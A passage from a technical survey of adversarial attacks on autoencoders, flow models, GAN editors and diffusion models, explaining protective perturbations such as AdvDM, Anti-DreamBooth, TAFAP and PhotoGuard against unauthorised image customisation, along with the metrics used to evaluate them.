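where J_E and J_D are the Jacobians of the encoder and decoder, the matrices of their slopes at that point. Either part can supply the amplification, and a decoder that shrinks the relevant direction can undo what the encoder did.

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, turned this into a guarantee by limiting each network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If both constants are 5 and nothing is random, a perturbation of length 0.03 can move the output by at most 5 × 5 × 0.03 = 0.75. They found constants between about 5 and 10 useful. Above that range, the models were no more robust than ordinary ones. Below it, the reconstructions were too poor, because an autoencoder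 that barely responds to small changes in its input also loses detail. Classifiers have a similar trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### Attacks on autoencoders

The early experiments were targeted. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) tried to make an autoencoder turn one picture into another, using MNIST digits and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. When they minimised the difference between the output and the target picture, the reconstruction only became blurry. They succeeded when they instead minimised the difference between the latents of the perturbed image and those of the target, plus a penalty C‖δ‖ on the size of the perturbation.

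Tabacof and colleagues ran the latent attack on 25 pairs of images, with 100 values of C for each pair. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions. As the perturbation grew, the output moved towards the target in nearly equal steps, until the latent matched the target's. The researchers had hoped for a sudden change, as happens with classifiers. When they ran the same test on classifiers, the probability of the wrong label did jump, but the logits moved steadily. The sudden failure of a classifier therefore comes largely from its last step, which turns logits into probabilities, and an image decoder has no equivalent step.

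Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latents instead of images. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its latent into a request for money. They compared three targeted attacks, mainly on a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder whose training also uses a second network that tries to tell its outputs from real images:

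- The classifier attack trains a classifier on the latents and then fools that classifier.
- The output attack uses the autoencoder's own training loss to bring the reconstruction close to the reconstruction of a target image.
- The latent attack brings the latent close to the target's latent.

The classifier attack did worst. On MNIST, the classifier gave the chosen label every time, but many of the decoded images did not show the chosen digit. The latent attack needed the smallest perturbations on MNIST, with an average ℓ2 length of 2.96, compared with 3.36 for the classifier attack and 3.68 for the output attack. A length of 2.96 corresponds to a typical change of about 27 levels out of 255 per pixel, which is easy to see. Random noise of the same size did not significantly change the reconstructions. The output attack took 734 seconds per 1,000 digits, compared with 236 for the latent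 attack, because it has to run the decoder at every step.

Kos and colleagues disputed the finding that attacking the output only blurs the reconstruction, since a similar attack had worked well for them. Their results varied by dataset. The output and latent attacks did equally well on MNIST, and the output attack did better on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. On SVHN, with zero as the target digit, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 from the output attack.

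Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, compared latent and output attacks on the same three datasets, using 20 image pairs from each. For each pair, they plotted how close the output came to the target against the size of the perturbation, and used the area under the curve to score the model's resistance, with 100 the highest. The models averaged 46 against latent attacks and 33 against output attacks, so output attacks were more effective overall. Most of the difference came from DRAW, an autoencoder that builds an image in steps. With 16 steps and attention enabled, DRAW scored 95 against latent attacks and 47 against output attacks. The plain variational autoencoder was slightly less resistant to latent attacks, scoring 25 against them and 27 against output attacks, so the better place to attack depends on the model's design. No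 attack in the study produced a good copy of the target without visibly changing the input.

These results may overstate how hard autoencoders are to attack, because a targeted attack has to produce one particular picture. The owner of a photograph usually needs only to ruin the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues tried an untargeted attack that pushed the latent as far as possible from its clean value, but it usually failed. They had penalised the size of the perturbation instead of capping it, and because the distance between latents can grow without limit, the penalty did not keep the perturbation small. Setting a fixed limit on the perturbation's size avoids this problem.

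Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced "maximum damage", an untargeted attack on the output. They describe it as maximising the distance from the original image, but their formula uses the distance from the clean reconstruction. Because a variational autoencoder's output is partly random, they call a model r-robust to a perturbation if its output is more likely than not to fall within a distance r of the clean reconstruction.

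They also derived how large a perturbation a model can withstand under this definition. To a first approximation, every perturbation is safe if its ℓ2 length is below

s · Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J_E‖.

Here s is the encoder's smallest standard deviation, p is the probability that an unperturbed image lands within r, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and ‖J_E‖ measures the overall steepness of the encoder's mean. With s = 0.5, p = 0.84 and ‖J_E‖ = 2, the safe length is about 0.25. A noisier or less steep encoder is more robust, until the noise itself spoils the reconstruction. In the experiments, raising the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty in training made the encoder noisier and less steep, and the attacks did less damage, but too high a weight ruined the reconstructions even without an attack.

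More recent work suggests that some autoencoders only appeared robust. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues point out that large singular values amplify a perturbation, while values near zero in a network's layers shrink the gradient on its way back to the pixels. The search then stalls although a damaging perturbation exists, much as it did against defensive distillation. Their attack, GRILL, maximises

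d(R(x + δ), R(x)) × (the sum of the distances at the intermediate layers).

By the product rule, the gradient includes the slope of each layer's distance multiplied by the damage to the output, so the early layers can still guide the search when the gradient from the output has nearly vanished.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five autoencoders, using a single perturbation for all images. On DiffAE, which decodes with a diffusion model, GRILL did 14% to 16% more damage than the best earlier attack. On NVAE, a deep variational autoencoder, it did up to 102% more damage when a defence corrected the latents. It did about as well as the older attacks on two autoencoders whose layers had no singular values close to zero, which fits the explanation. But the budgets for DiffAE were 0.21 to 0.30, far above 8/255 (about 0.03), so the DiffAE results are weak evidence about invisible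 perturbations.

### Flow models and face editors

A flow model converts an image into a latent through a chain of invertible steps. Running the steps backwards returns exactly the same image, so R(x + δ) = x + δ and an attack on the reconstruction achieves nothing. But the model can also calculate an image's likelihood, the probability density that its learned distribution gives to the image. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) replaced the classification loss in projected gradient descent with this likelihood and searched for the perturbation that lowered it most. An attack on a diffusion model can use the denoising loss in a similar way.

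Negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension is roughly the number of bits a model would need to store each pixel value. Raw storage takes 8. A flow model called GLOW needed 3.4 bits on clean CIFAR-10 images. An adversarial perturbation of up to 1 level per pixel value raised this to 6.3 bits, up to 4 levels to 320, and up to 8 levels to 2 million. Another flow model, RealNVP, went from 2.9 to 24.9 bits on CelebA under an adversarial perturbation of up to 8 levels, while random noise within the same limit raised it only to 5.8.

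A Gaussian distribution shows how such sensitivity can arise. Pope and colleagues proved that, for an image at the centre of the distribution, the most damaging direction is the one in which the data vary least. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of 0.2 from the centre lowers the log-likelihood by 0.02 in the first direction and by 2 in the second. Training GLOW on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images reduced its figure at 8 levels from 2 million to 5.9 and raised its figure for clean images only from 3.4 to 3.6.

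Other networks take an image and return an edited version. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff, 2020) attacked several of these networks, two years before DreamBooth appeared. All were generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. StarGAN changes hair colour, age or gender in a portrait, and GANimation changes the facial expression. pix2pixHD turns a map of labelled regions into a street scene, and CycleGAN turns zebras into horses or photographs into Monet paintings.

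They maximised the distance between the generator's output on the perturbed image, G(x + δ), and its output on the clean image, G(x), while keeping δ within an ℓ∞ budget. They counted an attack as successful if this distance, measured by a pixel score they call L2, reached 0.05.

| Network | ε | Success, one step | Success, 20 steps | Average score, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 1.525 |
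| GANimation | 0.05 | 0% | 34.9% | 0.046 |
| GANimation | 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 0.098 |
| pix2pixHD | 0.05 | 96% | 100% | 1.110 |
| CycleGAN, horses | 0.05 | 21% | 100% | 0.242 |
| CycleGAN, Monet | 0.05 | 22% | 100% | 0.802 |

On StarGAN they also tried pushing the output away from the input photograph, which scored 1.444, compared with 1.574 for pushing it away from the clean output. The gap is small, and the higher score went to the attack that maximised the quantity used for scoring. Attacks on StarGAN's intermediate layers reached at most 0.817, while a direct attack on its output with the same number of steps reached 1.365. Attacking an internal representation is therefore not always the better choice for editors, and the same is true for autoencoders.

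An editing model also takes an instruction, and the owner of a photograph doesn't know what someone will ask for. When Ruiz and colleagues computed the perturbation for one facial expression and then requested another from GANimation, 45.7% of attacks succeeded. Cycling through all the expressions while computing the perturbation raised this to 75.6%.

Another attack on GANimation had the opposite objective, keeping the edited picture as close as possible to the original. It reduced the average difference between input and output from 0.0215 to about 0.00005 when the requested expression was known. The editor returned the photograph almost unchanged, so the edit failed. For an autoencoder, the same result would be a near-perfect reconstruction.

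### Measuring a failed reconstruction

A classifier either keeps its label or changes it, so its failures are easy to count. An image model's output changes a little with almost any perturbation, as Camuto and colleagues point out, so researchers have to decide how much change counts as a failure. Ruiz and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.05 after looking at examples. GANimation's average in the table is 0.046, so a slightly lower threshold could have given a much higher success rate. On MNIST, Camuto and colleagues ran experiments with r = 4, which allows a typical error of about 36 levels per pixel, and Barrett and colleagues ran experiments with r = 8, which allows about 73. A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

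#### Distances between two images

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is −10 log₁₀ of that error, in decibels. It does not depend on how the error is arranged. Brightening every pixel by 16 levels out of 255 gives 24 decibels, and so does adding random static with a standard deviation of 16 levels, though the brightened picture looks nearly normal and the one with static looks grainy. Shifting a pattern of black and white stripes sideways by one stripe gives 0 decibels, the worst possible score, even though the picture still shows the same stripes.

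The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For windows a and b with means μ, variances s² and covariance s_ab, it is

[(2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2s_ab + c₂)] / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(s_a² + s_b² + c₂)],

averaged over all windows. The small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, prevent division by zero, and identical images score 1. Brightening a mid-grey window by 16 levels gives 0.99, so SSIM largely ignores that harmless change. The static from the previous example gives about 0.84 in a window of hair or leaves whose own standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.22 in a smooth window where it is 0.01. A portrait that is half textured and half plain wall would average about 0.53, although anyone could still recognise the sitter.

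Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs and measures the difference between their internal features. The weights on those features come from human judgements of similarity, and a higher score means a greater difference. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, preferred SSIM and LPIPS to plain pixel error because SSIM responds to structure and LPIPS is closer to human perception. But an adversarial perturbation can also fool the network LPIPS uses. If an attack maximises LPIPS, a high LPIPS score afterwards is weak evidence of visible damage.

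#### Measures on sets of images

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. It extracts features from every image with a trained network, fits a Gaussian to each collection's features, and computes

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^{1/2}),

where m and C are the means and covariance matrices and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. A low FID means that the two collections look alike overall. It doesn't test whether each output matches its own input. If a model returned every portrait in a collection under the wrong person's name, the FID would be zero, although every reconstruction had failed. FID also depends on the number of images and is unreliable for small sets.

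Precision is the share of generated images whose features lie close to those of some real image. It falls when outputs look broken, but a sharp portrait of the wrong person still counts as a good image. Both measures are better at showing that a customised model now produces unnatural pictures than that it has lost someone's likeness.

#### Identity, model judges and human judges

Identity similarity measures likeness directly. A face-recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score ignores clothes, background and image quality, so a face covered in streaks may still score as the same person. If the software can't find a face in a badly damaged image, it produces no vector, and researchers who leave out such images discard the attack's clearest successes. For objects and pets, researchers can compare general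 image features instead, as the DINO scores in the DreamBooth experiments do.

A model can also judge the output, for example a classifier that labels it or a vision-language model that answers questions about it. This makes large tests easier to run, but the model can make mistakes. Kos and colleagues' latent classifier gave the chosen label to every perturbed MNIST digit, including many that the decoder did not turn into the chosen digit. They got better judgements by encoding the reconstruction again and classifying the new encoding.

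Human judges can recognise a likeness in a damaged picture, but they are slow and expensive, and their answers depend on the question. When asked which of two portraits of the same woman looks better, they may choose the clean one every time, yet still say yes when asked whether the damaged one shows her. The first question suits a painter who wants imitations to look bad, but a woman who wants to keep her face out of fake pictures needs to know whether people can still recognise her.

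## Maximising the denoising error of a diffusion model

Pope and colleagues attacked flow models by lowering the likelihood the model assigns to an image. In *Adversarial Example Does Good*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) set out to do the same to diffusion models, so that painters could stop others from imitating their work. To do so, their method, AdvDM, maximises the denoising loss, which training minimises. Researchers still use this objective. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), for example, maximises the denoising loss on a surrogate model to protect people's photographs.

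### From a probability to a denoising loss

AdvDM starts from this definition of an adversarial example:

minimise p_θ(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where p_θ(x) is the probability density that a model with weights θ gives to the image x. A low density means that the model would almost never generate such an image. Liang and colleagues reasoned that the model would then fail to extract usable features from it.

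A flow model can calculate this density directly, but a diffusion model can't. It generates an image through a chain of noisy versions, x_T, …, x_1, and a great many chains can end in the same image. The density adds up all of them:

p_θ(x) = ∫ p_θ(x, x_1, …, x_T) dx_1 … dx_T.

With 1,000 steps and 16,384 latent values, this integral runs over about 16 million dimensions. Writing x′ for x + δ, Liang and colleagues replaced it as follows:

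1. Sample some chains instead of integrating over all of them, and minimise the average of p_θ(x′, x′_1, …, x′_T).
2. Instead of minimising the average density, maximise the average of its negative logarithm.
3. Inside the logarithm, divide p_θ by q(x′_1, …, x′_T | x′), the density of the noising process, which has a fixed formula.

The result is the variational bound, an average that can't fall below −log p_θ(x′). Ho and colleagues had shown that, apart from constants, this bound is a weighted sum of the denoiser's squared errors at all the steps, and that dropping the weights in training gave better pictures. AdvDM drops them too. For a latent diffusion model, the attack becomes

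maximise over δ the average over t and n of ‖n − n_θ(√ᾱ_t E(x + δ) + √(1−ᾱ_t) n, t)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Each part of this formula has a counterpart in the untargeted attack on a classifier.

| | Classifier | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | x + δ | The latent of x + δ, mixed with noise |
| Output | A probability for each label | An estimate of the noise |
| Correct answer | The label y, which stays the same | The noise n, which changes with every draw |
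| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Quantity to maximise | The loss on one input | The average loss over timesteps and noise |
| Limit on δ | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε | ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε |
| Sign of success | A wrong label | Poor pictures from a later edit or customisation |

An error in the noise estimate is also an error in the reconstructed latent, so the denoising loss is a kind of reconstruction loss. However, it compares the reconstruction with E(x + δ), the latent of the perturbed image, instead of E(x). If a perturbation moved the latent far from E(x) and the denoiser recovered the moved latent perfectly, the loss would be zero even if the decoded picture looked nothing like x.

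### The algorithm

AdvDM is projected gradient descent with a new random sample at each iteration:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Encode the current image, draw a random timestep t and fresh noise n, and mix them by the noising formula.
3. Run the denoiser, and calculate the gradient of its error with respect to every pixel value, back through the denoiser and the encoder.
4. Move every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the error, project onto the budget of 8/255, and return to step 2.

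The main experiments used 40 iterations. Unlike an attack that maximises the distance from the clean latent, AdvDM doesn't need a random start, because the gradient of the denoising loss is not normally zero at the original image.

Since t and n change every time, each gradient is a rough estimate of the slope of the average loss. Taking the sign makes this worse, because a pixel value moves by a full level however weak or uncertain its slope is. A value whose slope always has the same sign reaches the limit after eight iterations. If the sign were random, the value would still typically end about 5 levels from where it started, using much of the allowed change without raising the average loss. *Make the Most of Everything* (2025) reports that gradients from single random timesteps made the loss fluctuate widely during optimisation. Its method divides the timesteps into equal segments, draws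 one timestep from each and combines their gradients. With this method, the loss rose steadily.

Drawing every timestep with equal probability may also waste effort. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models*, attacked models that fill in missing regions or sharpen low-resolution pictures. Attacks did the most damage when they targeted a step about 80% of the way from the clean image to pure noise. Errors at noisier steps grow more as the picture is denoised, but the denoiser is also harder to disturb there, so this step was the best compromise. For pictures with large missing regions, the FID was 10.6 without an attack, 18.4 with AdvDM, and 22.9 when AdvDM targeted only the most vulnerable step.

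That result may not apply to customisation. The models Yu and colleagues attacked receive the perturbed picture as a reference, at full strength, at every step. In customisation, the noising formula multiplies the perturbed latent by √ᾱ_t, which is only about 0.04 at step 800 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. The most useful steps in customisation therefore probably have less noise.

### Does a higher loss mean a lower probability?

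AdvDM's derivation treats minimising an average density and maximising an average negative logarithm as equivalent, but a perturbation can increase the average negative logarithm without reducing the average density. Suppose only two chains lead to an image, each with a density of 0.5, and a perturbation changes these densities to 0.9 and 0.2. The average negative logarithm rises from 0.69 to 0.86, so the attack appears to have worked, but the average density also rises, from 0.50 to 0.55. Dividing by q doesn't cause this problem, because the noising process adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, which makes the average of log q the same for every image.

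The loss is also only an upper bound on −log p_θ(x′), so raising the loss doesn't necessarily raise −log p_θ(x′). If −log p_θ(x′) is 100 and the bound is 103, an attack that raises the bound to 110 may have made the image much less probable, or it may have left the probability unchanged and widened the gap from 3 to 10.

For an ideal denoiser the gap disappears. Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, proved that

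−log p(x) = (d/2) log(2πe) − ½ ∫ [d/(1+γ) − m(x, γ)] dγ,

where d is the number of values in the image, γ is the signal-to-noise ratio ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t), which runs from zero to infinity, and m(x, γ) is the ideal denoiser's mean squared error in recovering x at that ratio. Only m depends on the image. If a perturbation raises the ideal denoiser's total error across all noise levels, the image's probability has to fall.

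This supports the idea behind AdvDM, but a real attack doesn't meet the conditions of the proof. For an imperfect denoiser, Kong and colleagues again get an upper bound, which holds on average over the data, not for every image. An attack searches for inputs that the network denoises badly, and these are likely to be where it differs most from an ideal denoiser. AdvDM also samples timesteps uniformly, which weights the noise levels differently from the integral.

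### A one-dimensional example

A single number can stand in for the image. Suppose that the data follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and take the noise level at which ᾱ = 0.5. The noisy value is √0.5 x + √0.5 n, and the ideal denoiser estimates the noise as

0.5(x − μ) + 0.5n.

Subtracting this from n leaves an error of 0.5n − 0.5(x − μ). Squaring the error and averaging over n gives the loss:

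0.25(x − μ)² + 0.25.

The slope of the loss is 0.5(x − μ), which points away from the mean, so the attack pushes x towards less probable values, as the definition requires. But the gain is small. Moving x from μ + 1 to μ + 1.03, a change of roughly 8/255, raises the loss from 0.500 to about 0.515 and lowers the density by 3%. Repeating this for thousands of independent values still raises the loss by only 3%, because the original loss and the gain both grow in proportion to the number of values. In the linear classifier, by contrast, thousands of tiny changes could add up to cross a fixed threshold.

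The example also shows how maximising the loss at one noise level can lead to the wrong perturbation. Suppose the image has a second number, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, that starts 0.1 above its mean. Moving it up by 0.03 raises the loss by about 0.007, less than half as much as the same move did for the first number, but lowers the density by 29%. An attacker who could move only one number would choose the first to maximise the loss, but the second to minimise the density. At ᾱ = 0.99, where there is little noise, the same move raises the loss more for the second number (by 0.17) than for the first (by 0.0006).

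Real attacks do far more damage than a 3% rise in the loss would suggest, so they must exploit something this example lacks. They might exploit the trained denoiser's own mistakes or the encoder, which later experiments found accounts for most of the attacks' effect. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) found that maximising the training loss of a diffusion model used for purification distorted an image's structure less than attacks on customisation do.

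### AdvDM's experiments

The main test used textual inversion, which trains only a new word. Liang and colleagues took 1,000 photographs each of cats, sheep and airplanes from LSUN, a large collection of labelled photographs, and divided them into groups of five. They trained a word on each group for 5,000 steps and used it to generate 50 pictures, or 10,000 per category. Then they repeated the process with perturbed photographs. *Adversarial Example Does Good* reports these results:

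| Category | FID, clean | FID, perturbed | Precision, clean | Precision, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 34.94 | 127.04 | 0.564 | 0.171 |
| Sheep | 32.81 | 203.50 | 0.638 | 0.006 |
| Airplanes | 39.22 | 169.67 | 0.502 | 0.026 |

Fewer than 3% of the pictures generated after training on perturbed airplane images had features close to those of a real airplane picture. If the perturbation dominates the denoising loss during textual inversion, the word that minimises this loss may describe the perturbation's texture better than it describes an airplane.

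Liang and colleagues varied the budget on a smaller test, with 100 airplane photographs and 1,000 generated pictures.

| Budget | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 54.03 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.49 | 0.295 |
| 4/255 | 116.79 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.05 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.09 | 0.015 |
| 32/255 | 240.30 | 0.001 |

At a budget of 2/255 the FID hardly changed, although precision fell by more than half. Most of the increase in FID came between 2/255 and 8/255, and larger budgets added less. Increasing the number of iterations also had diminishing returns. Ten iterations gave an FID of 122.9 in 1.8 seconds per image, 40 gave 186.05 in 6.3 seconds, and 1,000 gave 211.88 in nearly three minutes.

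Liang and colleagues also compared AdvDM with other attacks under the same settings. Perturbations computed on an ordinary classifier barely raised the FID, from 55.19 for clean images in this comparison to 56.89. Projected gradient descent on the diffusion model's loss, without AdvDM's repeated sampling of noise and timesteps, reached 164.38, so the resampling did help. An attack on the encoder alone came close to AdvDM, with an FID of 175.34, and had a lower precision, 0.023 against AdvDM's 0.037. Judging from a few example pictures, Liang and colleagues preferred AdvDM's results because the airplanes lost their shape and colour, while the encoder attack mainly added noise to the background.

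The evidence for protecting an artist's style is weaker. Liang and colleagues trained words on 20 paintings by each of ten artists. Their published pictures show clear differences between clean and perturbed training sets, but they gave no measurements. They tested DreamBooth on a single case, 20 paintings by Van Gogh, in which the perturbation added chaotic textures to the output. The airplane results are also little evidence of whether the method can protect a face, since FID and precision are poor tests of likeness. Simple processing such as compression removed much of the effect.

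### Training on the perturbed images

DreamBooth is harder to disrupt because it retrains the model itself. AdvDM looks for a perturbation that gives a high loss under fixed weights, but DreamBooth then changes those weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. A photograph's owner therefore needs a perturbation that still works after the model has adapted to it.

Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, wrote this as one problem inside another:

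maximise over the perturbations the denoising loss of θ* on the clean photographs, where θ* minimises the DreamBooth loss on the perturbed photographs.

In adversarial training, the trainer solves the outer problem and the attacker solves the inner one. Here the order is reversed, because the owner perturbs the photographs before someone else trains on them. Maximising the trained model's loss on the clean photographs is a proxy for the real aim of stopping it from producing good pictures of the person. Van Le and colleagues count a defence as successful if the generated pictures look very bad, contain no recognisable person or show somebody else, and no single formula covers all three.

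Solving the problem exactly would mean working out how each pixel affects the outcome of about 1,000 training steps. Their simpler approximation trains one surrogate model on clean photographs of the person, freezes it, and perturbs the images to raise its loss. The better-known version alternates between training and perturbing:

1. Copy the current surrogate model, and train the copy briefly on clean photographs of the person.
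2. Use projected gradient descent on the copy to raise its denoising loss on the photographs to be protected.
3. Discard the copy, and train the original surrogate on the newly perturbed photographs.
4. Return to step 1.

The surrogate therefore trains on the perturbed photographs, as the eventual model will, so the next perturbations have to work on a model already trained on the earlier ones. The approximation still differs from the original problem because step 2 raises the loss on the perturbed photographs instead of the clean ones. It also uses only the surrogate's current weights, without calculating how the next round of training will change them.

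Van Le and colleagues ran their tests on photographs of 50 people from each of two face datasets, VGGFace2 and CelebA-HQ, with four protected photographs per person. The budget was 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth and generated 30 pictures per person for each prompt. For the prompt used in training, the table gives the share of pictures in which software found no face and, for the rest, how similar the face was to the real person's.

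| Method | VGGFace2, no face | VGGFace2, similarity | CelebA-HQ, no face | CelebA-HQ, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 7% | 0.63 | 10% | 0.68 |
| Frozen surrogate | 56% | 0.33 | 34% | 0.48 |
| Alternating | 63% | 0.33 | 31% | 0.50 |
| Alternating, with a target image | 7% | 0.57 | 6% | 0.64 |

The alternating method did best on VGGFace2, but on CelebA-HQ the frozen surrogate did slightly better and both methods were much weaker. These results therefore only modestly support the extra work of alternating. In a survey, 40 people looked at six VGGFace2 pictures of each person from each model. After the perturbation, the average number of good-quality pictures fell from 4.72 to 0.42, and the average number showing the right person fell from 3.70 to 1.16, or about one in five pictures.

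A smaller budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, gave a no-face rate of 44% and a similarity of 0.38 on VGGFace2. Raising the budget to 0.10 gave 76% and 0.21, but made the changes to the protected photographs much more visible. The perturbations also worked against LoRA, which customises a model with less computation by training small matrices added to its layers. Similarity fell from 0.52 to 0.23, and 64% of the pictures had no detectable face.

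The protection depends on the trainer having few clean photographs. With four perturbed training images, the similarity was 0.33. It rose to 0.43 when one of the four was clean, 0.53 when two were, and 0.61 when three were, almost as high as with no perturbation. Van Le and colleagues say the defence is still effective with two clean images, but 71% of the generated pictures then contained a detectable face, and the similarity of those faces was most of the way back to the unprotected level. The defence is therefore weaker for anyone who has already posted unprotected photographs online.

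### The size and direction of the error

Van Le and colleagues expected a common target image to help, because without one the perturbation on each photograph may push the model in a different direction, and the effects may cancel during training. Their targeted version failed badly, as the table shows, but the idea was sound. *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (2023) used a different targeted objective, ACE, and kept the alternation, with five training steps per iteration. It describes ACE as the first targeted attack to outperform untargeted ones on diffusion models.

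Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, investigated why direction matters. Let r = n_θ − n be the denoiser's error on an image. The gradient that updates the weights during customisation is then

2Jᵀr,

where J is the matrix of slopes of the denoiser's output with respect to the weights. AdvDM makes r longer but doesn't control where it points. Suppose two photographs produce the errors (3, 4) and (3, −4), each of length 5. If J is the same for both, the average update depends on the average error, (3, 0), which has a length of only 3. Two errors of (4, 0) are shorter individually, but they agree, and their average has a length of 4.

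Their objective rewards only the part of r that points along a fixed direction, which they take from the denoiser's average error on a chosen target image:

maximise ⟨r, r_target⟩ / ‖r_target‖.

Park and colleagues compared this objective with others using the same optimiser, a perturbation budget of 12/255 and LoRA customisation of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their score for faces multiplies the share of pictures with a detectable face by the similarity to the real person, so lower scores mean better protection.

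| Objective | Length of the error before customisation | Face score |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 40.5 | 0.406 |
| Raise the error in any direction, as in AdvDM | 57.4 | 0.346 |
| Match the target's error exactly | 33.2 | 0.360 |
| Raise the error along the target's direction | 52.1 | 0.069 |

AdvDM's objective roughly doubled the squared error, more than any other objective did, but still gave little protection. Matching the target's error exactly gave the error a consistent direction but made it smaller, which helps whoever is customising the model. Raising the error along a chosen direction worked far better than either, but the direction has to be a good one. When Park and colleagues used the same formula with the direction from ACE, the face score was 0.247.

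These experiments are strong evidence against using the denoising loss alone to measure protection. The comparison with published methods supports this conclusion. On 20 people from CelebA-HQ, the face score was 0.443 without protection, 0.345 with AdvDM, 0.311 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.151 with an attack on the encoder alone. Anti-DreamBooth lowered the score by about 30%. The averages that Van Le and colleagues reported for the same dataset imply a fall of about 44%, but they retrained all of a different version of Stable Diffusion.

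Park and colleagues also trained a small diffusion model to generate the perturbations. It takes about one second per new photograph, compared with 92 seconds for Anti-DreamBooth, and scored 0.061 on faces. Its perturbations were slightly more visible than other methods', but a weaker, less visible version still scored 0.084.

### Steering the whole course of training

A perturbation could also target the model's weights. Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory*, tried to perturb photographs of one person so that a model trained on them would learn to draw a different person. They argue that earlier targeted methods fail because each update to the perturbation is based on the model at a single point in training, and its influence fades as training continues.

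Their method, TAFAP, first customises a model on photographs of the target person and saves the weights after every training step. This record is the trajectory that the protected photographs should reproduce. The method then repeats the following procedure 2,000 times:

1. Load the saved weights W_i from a randomly chosen step i.
2. Train the model from there for eight steps on the perturbed photographs of the person to be protected, which gives the weights V.
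3. Compare V with W_{i+8}, the weights that eight steps on the target person's photographs had produced.
4. Calculate how each pixel affected the difference, back through all eight training steps, and adjust the perturbation to reduce it.

The loss is the squared distance between the two results, divided by how far the target's weights moved:

‖V − W_{i+8}‖² / ‖W_{i+8} − W_i‖².

The loss is 0 if training on the perturbed photographs has the same effect as training on the target's, and 1 if it leaves the weights unchanged. Minimising it is meant to produce photographs that train the model normally but towards the wrong face, not to raise the denoising error.

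Working back through eight training steps takes a lot of memory, so Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves most of the model's weights fixed. The saved weights take only about 3 megabytes per step. They used 12 photographs of each person at 256 × 256 pixels, with a budget of 0.05. After customisation, they measured similarity to both people.

| Method | Similarity to the protected person | Similarity to the target person |
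|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.536 | 0.042 |
| Anti-DreamBooth, alternating with a target | 0.226 | 0.147 |
| ACE | 0.405 | 0.177 |
| TAFAP | 0.202 | 0.393 |

TAFAP and the targeted Anti-DreamBooth hid the protected person about equally well, but Anti-DreamBooth distorted the faces, and the software found no face in 13% of its pictures. TAFAP's pictures had fewer visible defects, and the software found a face in every one. A person misusing the photographs would see a customisation that seemed to have worked, except that it produced the wrong face.

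The comparison covers only the targeted parts of the earlier methods, some of which were designed to ruin pictures rather than replace a face. Lee and colleagues report that the output sometimes blended the two faces. The method also needs photographs of a second person, whose face will then appear in whatever pictures the misuser makes.

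## Attacking the image encoder or the whole editing pipeline

AdvDM and its successors send every gradient through both the denoiser and the encoder. But when someone edits a photograph with a latent diffusion model, the encoder processes it first, so the photograph's owner can attack that network alone. The owner can also target the finished edit, which takes far more computation. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) tried both attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their tool, PhotoGuard.

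### PhotoGuard's encoder attack

The encoder attack solves

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where z_target is typically the latent of a plain grey image. It takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, each of 2/255, within a budget of 16/255. It needs the encoder's weights but never runs the denoiser. The method is the latent attack that researchers had used on autoencoders, with a grey rectangle as the target picture. The protected photograph looks almost normal to a person, but its latent resembles that of the grey image, and the editor works from the latent.

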